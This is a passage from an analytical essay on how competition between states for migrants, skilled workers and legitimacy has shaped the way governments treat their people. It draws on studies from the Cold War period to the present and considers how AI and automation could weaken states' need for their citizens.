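The economist Vernon Henderson objected in 1985 that new towns can form and boundaries can move. If the owner could have her street transferred to the honest town, the mayor would lose his power over her. The objection is fair for a growing suburb, but national borders rarely move, and there is almost no unclaimed land on which to found a new country.

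People who own no land may still be tied to a place by what they can't take with them, such as the bookkeeper's clients and family. A government can exploit those ties much as the mayor exploits the owner's land.

### Do people move for better government?

If people mainly chose towns for their services, cheaper travel should have made towns less alike, because people with similar tastes could gather more easily. Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, tested this on a sample of US municipalities and every municipality around Boston from 1870 to 1990, and on nearly all US counties from 1850 to 1990. They compared local taxes and spending, and characteristics that might indicate what residents wanted, such as age, religion and birthplace.

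Places grew more alike on almost every measure. Relative to the average, the variation in school taxes across municipalities fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992, and the variation in education spending across counties fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. The drop was often steepest in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the cost of travel and communication seems to have fallen fastest. The main exception was racial makeup in the Boston area, which Rhode and Strumpf attribute more to discrimination than to local services.

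Rhode and Strumpf cite a national survey in which only 5 per cent of households that had recently moved gave public services, including schools, as their main reason for moving. About half had moved for work, family or friends. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that services matter but have not been the main influence on where people live.

This is strong evidence that sorting doesn't fully explain where Americans live, but weaker evidence against the idea that competition restrains governments. If most people want the same things, competing towns might copy whichever one provides them best, which would also make towns more alike. State governments also took over much of the cost of schools during this period, which would have reduced the differences between towns regardless of what people wanted. And a town may try to please the few families who would move for better schools, which would benefit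 other residents too if the town can't treat those families differently.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin calls choosing a government by moving "foot voting", and argues that people make this choice more carefully than they vote. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study the issues, whereas someone who moves has to live with the consequences of a bad choice. The legal scholars Roderick Hills and Shitong Qiao used China as a case study to argue that foot voting is ineffective unless people can also vote at the ballot box.

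People who can't vote have sometimes got better terms because somebody badly needed their work. The economist Price Fishback found that coal companies in early twentieth-century West Virginia, where schools were segregated, pressed for better Black schools because these helped them compete for Black miners. During the Great Migration, when millions of Black Americans left the South, some Southern employers raised wages, but some officials tried to stop people from leaving. Macon, Georgia, demanded $25,000 for a licence to recruit workers for jobs elsewhere, and police pulled people off trains. A government that would be worse off if people left can treat them better or make it harder for them to leave.

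### The right to enter

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone may leave any country and return to their own, but it gives nobody a right to live in another one. Even if people are free to leave, their government doesn't have to compete to keep them when no other country will admit them.

The United Nations estimates that 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, were international migrants in 2024. The share was 2.9 per cent in 1990 and, according to the Migration Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, 2.6 per cent in 1960. These figures include everyone who lives outside their country of birth or citizenship, whenever they moved. Many of them did not choose where to live by comparing governments. At the end of 2024 there were 36.9 million refugees and 8.4 million people seeking asylum.

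More people would like to move than do. Gallup found in 2023 that about 16 per cent of adults worldwide would like to settle in another country if they could. Many of them would probably stay at home even if every border opened. Citizens of the European Union can live and work in any member country, but only about 14 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people live in one other than their own. An EU bookkeeper who speaks no German could move to Germany far more easily than to Canada, but she would still have to learn the language and find new clients.

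The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, counted 6.2 million new permanent immigrants to those countries in 2024, 4 per cent fewer than in 2023. Family members were the largest group, and the number of people admitted for work fell by about a fifth. Countries usually admit family members because of their family ties, not to attract skilled workers, so total immigration exaggerates how hard states compete for people. The *World Migration Report 2026*, from the UN's migration agency (IOM), finds that closing legal routes pushes migration onto irregular and more dangerous ones. People who arrive that way may escape a terrible government, but they have little bargaining power with the government of their new country.

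#### Why countries select by expected contribution

A generous country has a reason to be selective about immigrants, because people who expect to need its services gain most from moving there. Calabrese, Epple and Romano describe a similar problem among towns. Poorer households move into rich towns and rent or buy small homes, so they pay little property tax but use the same schools and parks. They find that when towns rely on property taxes, it is often more efficient for a central government to provide services. Rich towns respond to these arrivals by banning small homes, much as countries can keep people out by refusing visas.

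The Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the UK government's finances, estimated in 2024 what a migrant who arrives at 25 pays in tax and costs in services. One who earns an average wage leaves the government better off, partly because another country paid for her childhood schooling. One who always earns half the average will have cost it about £150,000 by pension age. Such estimates count only the effect on the public finances. If a badly paid carer looks after somebody's mother so that the daughter can go back to work, the estimate doesn't include that benefit.

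Canada gives applicants points for things that predict earnings, such as education and command of English or French. In its main scheme, single applicants in their twenties get 110 points for age, while those aged 45 get none. EU citizens can move freely between member countries, but after three months, those who aren't working, studying or looking for a job must have health insurance and enough money to avoid becoming a burden on that country's welfare system.

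A state can't easily remove residents once they become citizens, so it tries to judge what they will contribute before admitting them. Its own citizens don't face that test, and human rights law forbids it to expel them. Citizenship is therefore the main protection for the people who would cost the most to serve, since other states won't compete for them.

*Absurdities of the Tiebout Model* extends this reasoning to social insurance. If governments competed like shops, they would charge for it according to risk, as private insurers do, and poor people would pay more because they are more likely to claim. No country works quite like that, because voters would object and most people can't leave easily enough to force their government to do it. The difficulty of moving thus protects poor residents a little, because it helps a state keep taxing rich residents to support them.

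### The contest for talent

Most skilled foreigners who take jobs at US technology companies start on an H-1B visa. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000, up from a few thousand dollars, for each new petition for a worker outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it, and a federal judge upheld it that December. Foreign students already in the United States could generally still change to an H-1B without their employer paying the fee.

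If a worker stays for the six years that the visa normally allows, the fee comes to about $17,000 a year. A company that expects an AI researcher to earn it millions can easily pay this, but a rural school that needs a maths teacher can't. The administration also changed the visa lottery, which had given every applicant the same chance, to favour those with higher wages. Both changes made the United States a worse option for an ordinary engineer in Bangalore, but hardly changed what it offers the few people whom companies want most.

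China, by contrast, made entry easier in October 2025 by introducing the K visa for young foreigners with degrees in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from an employer. Many Chinese people complained online, because graduates were already struggling to find jobs. China's 2020 census found fewer than 850,000 foreigners living on the mainland, less than one in a thousand residents. Foreign researchers there have to accept censorship and have no say in who governs them, so China may have to pay them more than a freer country would.

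European governments tried to recruit scientists who were worried about cuts to US research. In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million programme that included larger grants for researchers who moved to the EU. Britain and several EU countries started their own funds. These sums are modest compared with what AI companies pay, but a climate scientist or historian of medicine isn't choosing between a European grant and a job at an AI company.

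A country can compete for highly skilled workers while making it harder for most students and temporary workers to come, as Canada did in November 2025. Its government promised C$1.7 billion to recruit leading researchers and a faster immigration route for holders of US H-1B visas. It also cut its target for new temporary residents from about 674,000 in 2025 to 385,000 in 2026, after housing costs had made large-scale immigration unpopular.

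The United Arab Emirates offers some foreigners a ten-year "golden visa" that doesn't tie them to an employer. Professionals can qualify with a salary of 30,000 dirhams a month, about $8,200, and investors by owning property worth 2 million dirhams. Visa holders can sponsor any number of domestic workers, who have the far weaker protections that Gulf states give most migrants.

Data on AI researchers suggest that the US still has a large lead but is attracting fewer newcomers. MacroPolo, a research project on China's economy, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. In 2019, 59 per cent of the top fifth of researchers worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China. By 2022 those shares were 42 and 28 per cent. Nearly half of the 2022 group had taken their first degree in China, so China was keeping more of the people it trained.

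The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. But Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. A country can benefit for years from the researchers it has already attracted, which may be why a government sees little immediate harm in discouraging new ones. The index figures don't show how much of the fall came from US policy, since China and other countries were also offering researchers better jobs.

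### Better government or private privileges

A state can attract a worker with scarce skills by improving things everybody uses, such as the air, the courts and the schools, or by giving her a benefit of her own, such as a tax break. The choice depends largely on how many people the state wants to attract.

Suppose a country of 10 million people wants to attract 5,000 foreign researchers. It could improve its public schools at a cost of 300 euros per resident, or 3 billion euros. Or it could give each researcher 10,000 euros towards a private school, which would cost 50 million. If it cares only about attracting the researchers, it will pay for the private schools. But if it needs 500,000 nurses, teachers and engineers, giving each of them 10,000 euros would cost 5 billion, so improving the public schools would be cheaper. In this example, improving the public schools is cheaper only if the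 country wants to attract more than 300,000 people.

The example leaves out existing residents. In a democracy, they may vote for better schools anyway, and the hope of attracting researchers could slightly strengthen their case. The newcomers may also pay taxes that help fund the schools. The example also leaves out that some things are hard to provide to only a few people. A government can build a quiet compound with its own guards, but it can't give 5,000 people clean air while the rest of the city breathes smog.

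A state can attract foreign workers with tax breaks that its other residents don't get. In 1991, Denmark introduced a low flat tax for highly paid foreigners, who could use it for their first few years in the country. Henrik Kleven and colleagues compared people just above the salary threshold with people just below it and found that the scheme roughly doubled the number of highly paid foreigners. A Danish engineer on the same salary still paid the normal rate, though she might have gained from working with the newcomers.

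The United Arab Emirates has made some reforms that mainly serve the foreigners it wants to attract and others that apply to everyone. Dubai built a financial district with its own commercial courts, which work in English and apply common law, because foreign companies trusted those rules more. A construction worker with a complaint about his wages normally has to take it elsewhere. In 2020, the country stopped treating it as a crime for unmarried couples to live together. This made the country more attractive to skilled foreigners, but the change applied to everyone else too. It cost the government little money and did not weaken its hold on power. Governments competing for talent will probably find such reforms much easier than letting people vote or criticise their rulers.

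Skilled people may also benefit others by complaining and pressing for improvements after they arrive, which Hirschman called voice. But if the state pays for their children to go to private schools, it loses the complaints that he thought might have improved public schools.

Some governments have begun to base migrants' rights on their earnings. In November 2025 the UK government proposed that most migrants should wait ten years before they could settle permanently, up from five. People earning over £125,140 could settle after three years, while those who had claimed benefits might wait up to twenty. Because such a system sets different terms for each group, a government can compete for top earners while giving other migrants worse terms.

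### How automation would change the contest

Almost everyone states now try to attract can offer useful work. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that automation would remove the main economic reason to admit them. The strongest case for immigration in rich countries is that a larger workforce benefits everyone, and even Trump has expanded a visa for seasonal workers. Without that case, admitting a migrant who lives on welfare would mean taking money from voters to support someone who can't vote.

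The essay allows for robots taking jobs in stages. If AI first replaced office workers, many of them would look for manual jobs, and employers would need fewer migrants. Better robots could then take the manual jobs too. A few highly skilled migrants would remain valuable, and rich countries might still need carers from abroad.

AI could take away both the hope some people in poor countries have of a better job abroad and the chance for many of those countries to grow rich by exporting clothes and other simple goods, as China and South Korea did. If machines made those goods more cheaply, governments might live by selling minerals and have little reason to look after their people. People would then gain less by leaving, just when they had more need to leave. The Argument allows that cheap AI could also bring poor countries better education and health care and help them build industries of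 their own. A reader of the essay asked what evidence there was that a robot would soon sew more cheaply than a worker in a poor country. The question is reasonable, since much of AI's recent progress has been in work done on computers.

The usual argument that states will keep needing migrants is that their populations are ageing. Japan, where nearly three in ten people are over 65, decided in 2024 to admit up to 820,000 foreigners over five years to work in occupations with shortages, including nursing care. Other ageing countries will need similar help for as long as machines can't lift frail people out of bed and reassure them. But these countries need migrants because they lack workers and tax revenue. If robots could provide the care and taxes on AI companies paid the pensions, an ageing country would have no more economic need for young migrants than any other country. The need would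 last longest in jobs where old people want a human being, and displaced office workers could do some of those jobs.

AI researchers may also become less scarce. Each one is extremely valuable now, but AI systems have begun to do some of their work. If that continues, states will compete for computing power and the owners of capital instead of researchers. As states have fewer people to attract, offering those people private privileges becomes cheaper relative to improving schools and hospitals, as in the example above. Before states stopped competing for talent, they would probably be competing for only a few thousand people, who send their children to private schools.

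States want some residents for the money they spend. Portugal gives residence permits to foreigners who live on pensions, rents or dividends. In 2026 a single applicant needs about 920 euros a month, the same as the Portuguese minimum wage. Thailand has a ten-year visa for pensioners with an income of $80,000 a year. Automation would not make these people less welcome, and it could make them more welcome if fewer local people had money to spend. They want safe streets and good hospitals, which other residents can use too. But they also need housing, and when they bid for flats in Porto, owners gain and tenants such as the bookkeeper pay higher rents.

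Remote workers also bring foreign income, and many countries now have visas for them. Portugal's visa requires an income of four times the minimum wage. Remote workers fit Tiebout's model better than most people do, because they can keep the same job wherever they live. AI translation could make moving easier by helping them deal with landlords and tax offices in languages they don't speak. But AI is best placed to take over the kind of work that people can do remotely on a laptop.

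If many people come to live on payments from the state, their ability to leave will depend on the form of those payments. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund but stops paying people who move away permanently. If Portugal gave the bookkeeper a monthly allowance on the same condition, she would lose her income by emigrating, and few countries would admit her without one. If she instead owned shares in a fund and could collect the returns anywhere, she would have the dividend income that Tiebout imagined, and countries that welcome retired investors would have the same reason to welcome her. But if the fund paid her 300 euros a month, she would fall well short of the 920 that Portugal, for example, requires of foreigners.

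## States competing for legitimacy

Legitimacy is people's belief that a government has the right to rule. Where most people hold that belief, they pay taxes and obey laws without much policing. Even people who will never emigrate can compare their government with others, and if they see a rival system treating its people better, the belief may weaken. Their government may then have to treat them better to keep their cooperation.

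Suppose the bookkeeper in Porto learns that patients in Spain wait half as long for an operation. She doesn't want to live in Spain, but she may vote against her government, and an opposition party can cite Spain as proof that shorter waits are possible. If Portugal and Spain were competing for allies, an undecided country might also compare their hospitals when choosing which to follow. Portugal's government will shorten the waits if losing votes, taxes or allies would hurt it more than spending the money. A government that doesn't face elections could instead keep the figures secret and arrest anyone who publishes them.

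Economists call a mild version of this "yardstick competition". Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that US governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but less so if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. Voters didn't have to move for this to work, as long as they knew roughly what the neighbours were paying. Communist and capitalist governments competed much harder in the twentieth century, because each side denied that the other had any right to rule.

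### Fear of revolution after 1917

Norway's parliament voted down an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915, then passed one unanimously in 1919. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that the Russian Revolution caused the change. Radicals had taken over the Norwegian Labour Party, which in 1919 joined the Comintern, Moscow's new international organisation of revolutionary parties. Politicians and employers who had fought reform for years began to fear a revolution in Norway.

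The Norwegian archives contain unusually frank statements about this. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, a summary of the book, Rasmussen and Knutsen quote a leading Conservative who saw a choice between electoral reform and a civil war ending in a workers' dictatorship. Parliament gave the socialists a fairer voting system the same year. In 1923 a Conservative minister said that old-age pensions had nothing to do with socialism and were "policy aimed at the preservation of society". Norway was neutral in the First World War, so a debt to returning soldiers can't easily explain the reforms.

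To see whether Norway was typical, Rasmussen and Knutsen compared countries where the Bolsheviks had invited a party or union to the Comintern's first congress with countries where they had not. Moscow invited only groups it considered radical, so an invitation was a sign to the rich and powerful that they had revolutionaries at home. Among 87 countries in 1919, those with invitations had a legal working week about 10.8 hours shorter than the rest. The estimate was the same when the researchers followed countries over time and allowed for lasting differences between them. The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in various earlier years. It remained when they separately accounted for wartime mobilisation, union membership, inflation and the presence of a social democratic party.

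The figure of 10.8 hours exaggerates what workers gained. Rasmussen and Knutsen explain in *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* that they counted any country without a law on working hours as having a 72-hour week. A country whose workers already did 54 hours would therefore appear to cut 24 hours, rather than 6, by passing a 48-hour law. The data also largely miss hours set by union agreements, which mattered more than laws in Britain and the United States. In a simpler comparison that avoids much of this problem, countries with invitations were about 40 percentage points more likely to pass a law in 1919 that shortened the working week. But one test found no statistically significant effect outside Europe, and so many things changed in Europe at the end of the war that no set of controls can fully separate their effects.

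These reforms also owed more to fear of revolt than to a comparison of living standards. Russia in 1919 was an example of workers taking power, and it offered help to anyone who wanted to copy it. But it was hungry and in a civil war, so it was hardly offering workers better terms. Oman's rulers later built hospitals under similar pressure from a rebellion. A foreign rival can therefore lead a government to treat its people better, even if the rival doesn't treat its own people well, provided that enough of those people want to follow the rival and could cause trouble for their government.

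### The Cold War and the welfare state

The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1990 that Stalin, however badly he treated Russians, had done ordinary Westerners some good, because fear of communism had given Western workers social security and full employment. Obinger and Schmitt (2011) tested this idea in *Guns and Butter?*, using data from 16 West European and five communist countries between 1961 and 1989. They examined whether a country's social spending grew faster in a given year if social spending had previously grown faster in the rival bloc, allowing for economic growth, the number of old people and other influences.

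Obinger and Schmitt found that when average social spending in one Cold War bloc rose by one per cent of national income, spending in a typical country on the other side rose by an extra 0.28 per cent the following year. The effect was strongest in the 1970s and absent in the 1960s. But when they looked at Western countries alone, with a fuller set of controls, they found a significant effect only for the 1970s and none over the whole period.

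Other results fit the theory poorly. Obinger and Schmitt had expected rivalry to matter more in countries near the other bloc, where people knew more about life across the border, and in countries with strong communist parties. They found neither pattern. The oil shocks of the 1970s could also have raised social spending in both blocs. The link between rivalry and spending remained when the researchers allowed for those shocks, but a statistical link can't show that policymakers were responding to the other bloc's social programs.

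The study may also have missed the effect that Hobsbawm had in mind. It measures how governments reacted to yearly changes in the rival bloc's spending, whereas he was writing about the existence of an alternative. A steady fear of communism would hardly show up in such data. The study also begins in 1961, after many West European countries had made their big post-war reforms. Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme?*, finds that in the 1950s people arguing about pensions in both German states constantly compared the two systems, but he concludes that the rivalry influenced pensions much more in East Germany than in West Germany.

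*The Impact of System Competition on Social Policy* (Obinger, 2025) explains that Western governments could claim a right to rule because people had elected them, while communist governments had to rely on results. They had promised workers a better life than capitalism could give them. About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall closed the border in 1961. After that, the government no longer had to offer people much to stop them from leaving.

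East Germany's government did more for its people in the 1970s than before. It started a programme to build over a million flats, raised pensions, and gave mothers paid leave and shorter hours. By the 1980s, subsidies on everyday goods took more than a fifth of the state budget. A member of the party leadership complained that people wanted job security from East Germany and department stores from West Germany. East Germans could hardly emigrate by then, so this is good evidence that comparison with another state can lead a government to treat people better even when they can't easily leave. But the government also remembered the workers' uprising of 1953 and had watched riots bring down Poland's leader in 1970, so fear of revolt was also part of the reason.

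East Germany couldn't afford all this. Obinger describes how communist governments borrowed from the West to pay for consumer goods while also spending heavily on armies and secret police. Cutting any of this spending would have endangered the regime, but the total helped to ruin the economy. Competition for legitimacy gave East Germans better flats and pensions only while the state could pay for them.

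The Cold War also sometimes held back welfare. In the United States, conservatives called public welfare a step towards socialism, and anti-communist investigators targeted civil servants who favoured reform. Obinger thinks this slowed the growth of the American welfare state in the late 1940s and 1950s. Rivalry makes a policy harder to defend if voters associate it with the enemy, even when the policy would help them. An opponent of public health insurance, for example, could point out that the Soviet Union had it.

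Economic growth and elections probably did more than communism to build Western welfare states. Growth gave governments money to spend, and voters wanted pensions and health care. Mass warfare may also have contributed. According to a ScienceNordic article about the book *Warfare and Welfare*, the world wars almost always increased social spending in the long run. Soviet rivalry probably added to these pressures in some countries, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much.

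### Civil rights and world opinion

In 1957 an Alabama court sentenced Jimmy Wilson, a Black man, to death for robbing a white woman of less than two dollars. Newspapers around the world reported the sentence, and letters poured into the governor's office. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the governor how much attention the case was getting abroad. The governor spared Wilson's life, but Wilson stayed in prison for years.

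In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak uses diplomatic cables, foreign press reports, presidential papers and court documents to argue that segregation embarrassed the United States while it was competing with the Soviet Union for allies among newly independent countries in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". When the court ruled against school segregation in 1954, the government's foreign radio station, Voice of America, broadcast the news to Eastern Europe within an hour.

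Dudziak's documents show that officials used this argument, but not how much it changed what they did. The Supreme Court's opinion doesn't mention communism. Lawyers use whatever argument might work, and officials who already opposed segregation had good reason to bring up the Cold War when talking to people who didn't. Black Americans had also moved in large numbers to northern states where they could vote, and civil rights organisations had spent decades bringing lawsuits. Foreign newspapers printed photographs of police dogs attacking marchers in Birmingham in 1963 only because people were marching. Foreign opinion seems most likely to have given the movement leverage over a government that might otherwise have ignored it for longer.

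The government also tried to improve its image without making reforms. In 1950, the State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport, partly because he had criticised American racism while abroad. Dudziak argues that the Cold War helped reforms that made American democracy look better, such as ending legal segregation, but made it dangerous to criticise economic inequality. A Black family could still be too poor to use the rights it gained, such as the right to eat in a restaurant.

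### After the rival had gone

If rivalry with communism was protecting people in the West, they should have become worse off when that rivalry ended. *Bringing the World Back In* describes two opposite expectations from the years after the Cold War. Governments might spend more on welfare because they no longer needed such large armies, or the people in power might see less reason to pay for it because they no longer had a socialist alternative to worry about.

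Western governments generally kept their welfare states. According to the OECD, average public social spending in its member countries rose from about 17 per cent of GDP in 1990 to about 21 per cent in 2022. Much of the increase paid for pensions and health care for ageing populations, so it doesn't prove that governments had become more generous. The United States limited how long poor families could receive cash benefits in 1996, but it had raised tax credits for low-paid workers in 1993 and expanded children's health insurance in 1997. Obinger finds the same mixture of cuts and new benefits across Western countries.

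Some of the changes people attribute to the end of the Cold War began before it ended. Britain cut its top rate of income tax on earnings from 83 per cent in 1979 to 40 per cent in 1988, and the United States cut its top rate from 70 to 28 per cent over the 1980s, both before the Berlin Wall fell. The United States did not bring back segregation after 1991, although the Supreme Court weakened an important part of the Voting Rights Act in 2013.

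Norway's history suggests why a reversal might be hard to see. The eight-hour day survived after fear of revolution faded in about 1923, while proposals to bring companies under public ownership failed. Rasmussen and Knutsen find that countries which had faced a greater threat in 1919 still had shorter legal working weeks when the Cold War ended. They think the new communist parties helped by keeping up the pressure, and people usually defend a right they already have. If so, the loss of a rival would stop new reforms before it undid old ones.

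That explanation makes the theory difficult to refute, because supporters can cite growing welfare as evidence that rivalry works and stable welfare as evidence that reforms last. A better test would be whether governments after 1991 responded more slowly to new needs, such as care for very old people, than they would have with a communist rival. But nobody can observe how they would have responded. The evidence shows neither a clear reversal nor that the pressure was unimportant.

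### Rival promises about AI

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published AI plans within three days of each other. The US plan promised Americans a "new golden age" and made winning the AI race its central goal. It said AI should help workers and proposed more retraining. It also proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, warning that allies might otherwise turn to rivals. China's premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to share China's experience with developing countries.

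Both governments were appealing to undecided countries, much as their predecessors did in the Cold War. But a promise made to impress foreigners may do little for residents. Obinger notes that the social rights promised in the 1936 Soviet constitution went largely unfulfilled at home and served mainly as a signal abroad. The American plan is also openly meant to sell American products, and China's offer to share technology gives its companies new customers too. Neither plan gives a bookkeeper in Ohio or Chengdu a claim to any of the profits.

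A change in workers' terms would be better evidence than a speech. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company couldn't lawfully dismiss a man merely because AI had taken over his work. The ruling protects employees, but worry about unemployment at home is enough to explain it, and it may have nothing to do with America.

The present rivalry may also put less pressure on governments to be generous. Soviet communism promised equality and a job for everyone, whereas Obinger describes the emerging conflict as one between democracy and autocracy, with different kinds of capitalism on both sides. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that would encourage laziness. If neither side promises to look after people without work, neither puts pressure on the other to do it better. That could change if one of them paid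 its people a share of the income from AI, because the other's citizens would soon ask why they weren't getting one.

### Free AI from the government

Some governments have begun offering residents AI itself. These schemes differ in who can use them and what the government wants from them.

- Estonia launched AI Leap in 2025, initially for about 20,000 pupils in upper secondary school. It provides AI tools and trains teachers to use them.
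- Singapore announced in its 2026 budget that citizens who take certain AI courses would get six months of premium AI tools free.
- Malta agreed with OpenAI in 2026 to give people who complete a free AI course a year of ChatGPT Plus, the company's $20-a-month plan.
- South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, promised free AI for everyone when he ran for office in 2025. His government has since funded Korean companies to build a national model.

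Lee's promise was plainly a bid for votes, but paying Korean companies to build the model is industrial policy. Estonia's and Singapore's schemes look mostly like attempts to train a more productive workforce, which is a reason to offer AI only while a government expects people to work. Malta's scheme may serve as both training and a popular gift. It also brings OpenAI many new users, some of whom may start paying when the free year ends.

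Some reported plans to give a whole country free ChatGPT Plus were never announced or never got past discussion. In May 2025 many news sites reported that everyone in the United Arab Emirates would get it free, but OpenAI had said only that it would "enable ChatGPT nationwide", without mentioning free subscriptions. In Britain, a minister and Sam Altman discussed giving everyone ChatGPT Plus, which could have cost about £2 billion, but the idea went no further.

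Even a generous free-access scheme gives people little compared with what they could lose. A year of an assistant that costs 20 euros a month is worth 240 euros to a bookkeeper who would have bought it anyway, but she is much worse off if her clients also get it and stop needing her. Free access could still be useful if it lasted, let people choose among companies, and kept their conversations from the government. If Portugal introduced such a scheme because its voters had seen Malta's, that would be stronger evidence of rivalry between states.

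### Approval without better terms

Comparison between states protects people only if they know what life is like elsewhere. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship. About half never used them, and those who did rarely read foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit foreign news sites, many kept reading them and came to trust their government less. So a censor may only need to make foreign information inconvenient to find, since most people won't look for it.

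Foreign information doesn't always reduce support for a government. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden, where the signal didn't reach. The viewers were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. Kern and Hainmueller think West German television made life there more bearable, because people watched it mainly for entertainment. This finding counts against the theory that seeing a richer rival makes people demand more. AI assistants could make people either more demanding or more content. They can explain another country's health system in any language, but they can also entertain people or tell them what a government wants them to hear.

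Legitimacy also matters less to rulers who need less cooperation, so a government funded by taxes on AI companies and able to police its streets with machines could tolerate more contempt from its citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that advanced AI could give states far greater powers of surveillance and control. They also describe the opposite danger, that people and organisations outside government could gain so much from AI that the state loses authority. If an AI company gave the bookkeeper quicker legal and medical help than Portugal did, she might start comparing the two. Portugal might respond by improving its services, or it might leave her to rely on the company, which she can't vote out.

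Even rulers who don't face fair elections spend heavily to win public approval. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages. China's government says it spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan of public money over eight years on reducing rural poverty. When Vladimir Putin's government proposed raising Russia's retirement age in 2018, his approval rating fell sharply. He went ahead, but reduced the planned increase for women from eight years to five.

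Rulers may want approval because unpopularity encourages rivals within the government, or simply because they like to be admired. Those reasons could survive automation. But all three governments still needed many people to run the state, and keeping people content was often cheaper than forcing them to obey. Suppose better hospitals would cost a government 100 euros per resident, and controlling the anger over bad ones would cost 120. A ruler who cares only about staying in power will improve the hospitals. If AI cuts the cost of better hospitals to 50 euros and the cost of control to 10, the same ruler will choose control, even though better hospitals have become much cheaper.

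A ruler can also buy the loyalty of the few people he still needs. Obinger notes that communist governments gave members of the security services special benefits, notably better pensions. An automated state would have fewer such people to pay, and it could give its engineers and police commanders everything a rival's citizens enjoy. Knowing how well people live elsewhere would then give the bookkeeper little power to improve her terms.

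## When rivalry rewards neglect

A government that no longer needs its people may neglect them simply because it can, and rivalry with other states could also give it a reason to. For the past two centuries, countries that taught people to read, kept them healthy and let them start businesses have generally grown richer and stronger than countries that didn't. If machines did the work and the fighting, spending on education and health would no longer make a country stronger, and a rival that put the same money into chips or weapons could pull ahead. Portugal might then cut the bookkeeper's pension even if its ministers wished her well, because they feared what a harsher country would do with the money it saved by cutting its own pensions.

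### How competition shapes states

In *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly, Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that competition limits which kinds of states can survive, and that technology helps determine which kinds do. "Anarchy" here means only that there is no authority above states to keep the peace. If a useful technology works best when a few people control it, competition can favour unequal states even if most people would rather live in an equal one.

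Say three neighbouring kingdoms each rely on a militia of free farmers. Armoured cavalry turns out to win battles, but a knight's horses and armour take the income of a whole village. One king hands his farmers' land to knights and starts winning. The other two can do the same or lose their kingdoms. Either way the farmers end up working for a lord, and if all three kings have knights, no kingdom is safer than before.

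Dafoe gave a short version of the argument in February 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He answered the claim that a technology only opens a door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Everyone can ignore a useful technology until one group adopts it, but then the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Rivalry therefore tends to enlarge the states that gain power fastest and to shrink or change the rest, a tendency called selection pressure.

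Selection pressure can help ordinary people. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, attributes the success of sovereign territorial states partly to their economic reforms, such as common weights and measures, which accompanied a greater capacity to wage war. Merchants gained from those reforms too. But a state can also become powerful at its people's expense. Levine and Modica (2011), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, model societies that fight one another while outsiders have little influence. One state tends to dominate the rest, and in a simple example it has wastefully high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), monarchies tend to arise when the main military technology favours looters, such as horsemen, over producers.

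David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that Western states have treated people well for two or three hundred years because they needed people, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects that once states no longer need people, those that still let people take part meaningfully will have "a competitive disadvantage".

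Duvenaud argues that investors would earn more from machines than from educating people, and that putting a human in charge of anything important would look as irresponsible as letting a child perform surgery. He expects many people who lived on state payments to become full-time activists, because they could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more. Governments would keep shifting towards whichever group was winning at the time, and he thinks they would be under constant pressure unless they found some way to take power from their citizens.

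*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes competition between states to their need for security, since none can count on help from the others. It also says that AI's ability to automate work could become the source of a state's economic competitiveness. Even a government that is neither greedy nor aggressive could therefore feel that it had to keep up with a rival it would rather ignore.

Duvenaud claims that paying for people's needs will hold a state back in competition, and that giving them a say will too. A state could do either without the other, and one may hold it back much more than the other.

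### What people got from mass armies

If states treated people well because they needed them to fight, people should have gained most when armies were largest. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, studies 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. It finds that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century because governments could move and supply more men. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The paper finds little evidence that the French Revolution, famous for its citizen army, was a turning point in how many people states mobilised.

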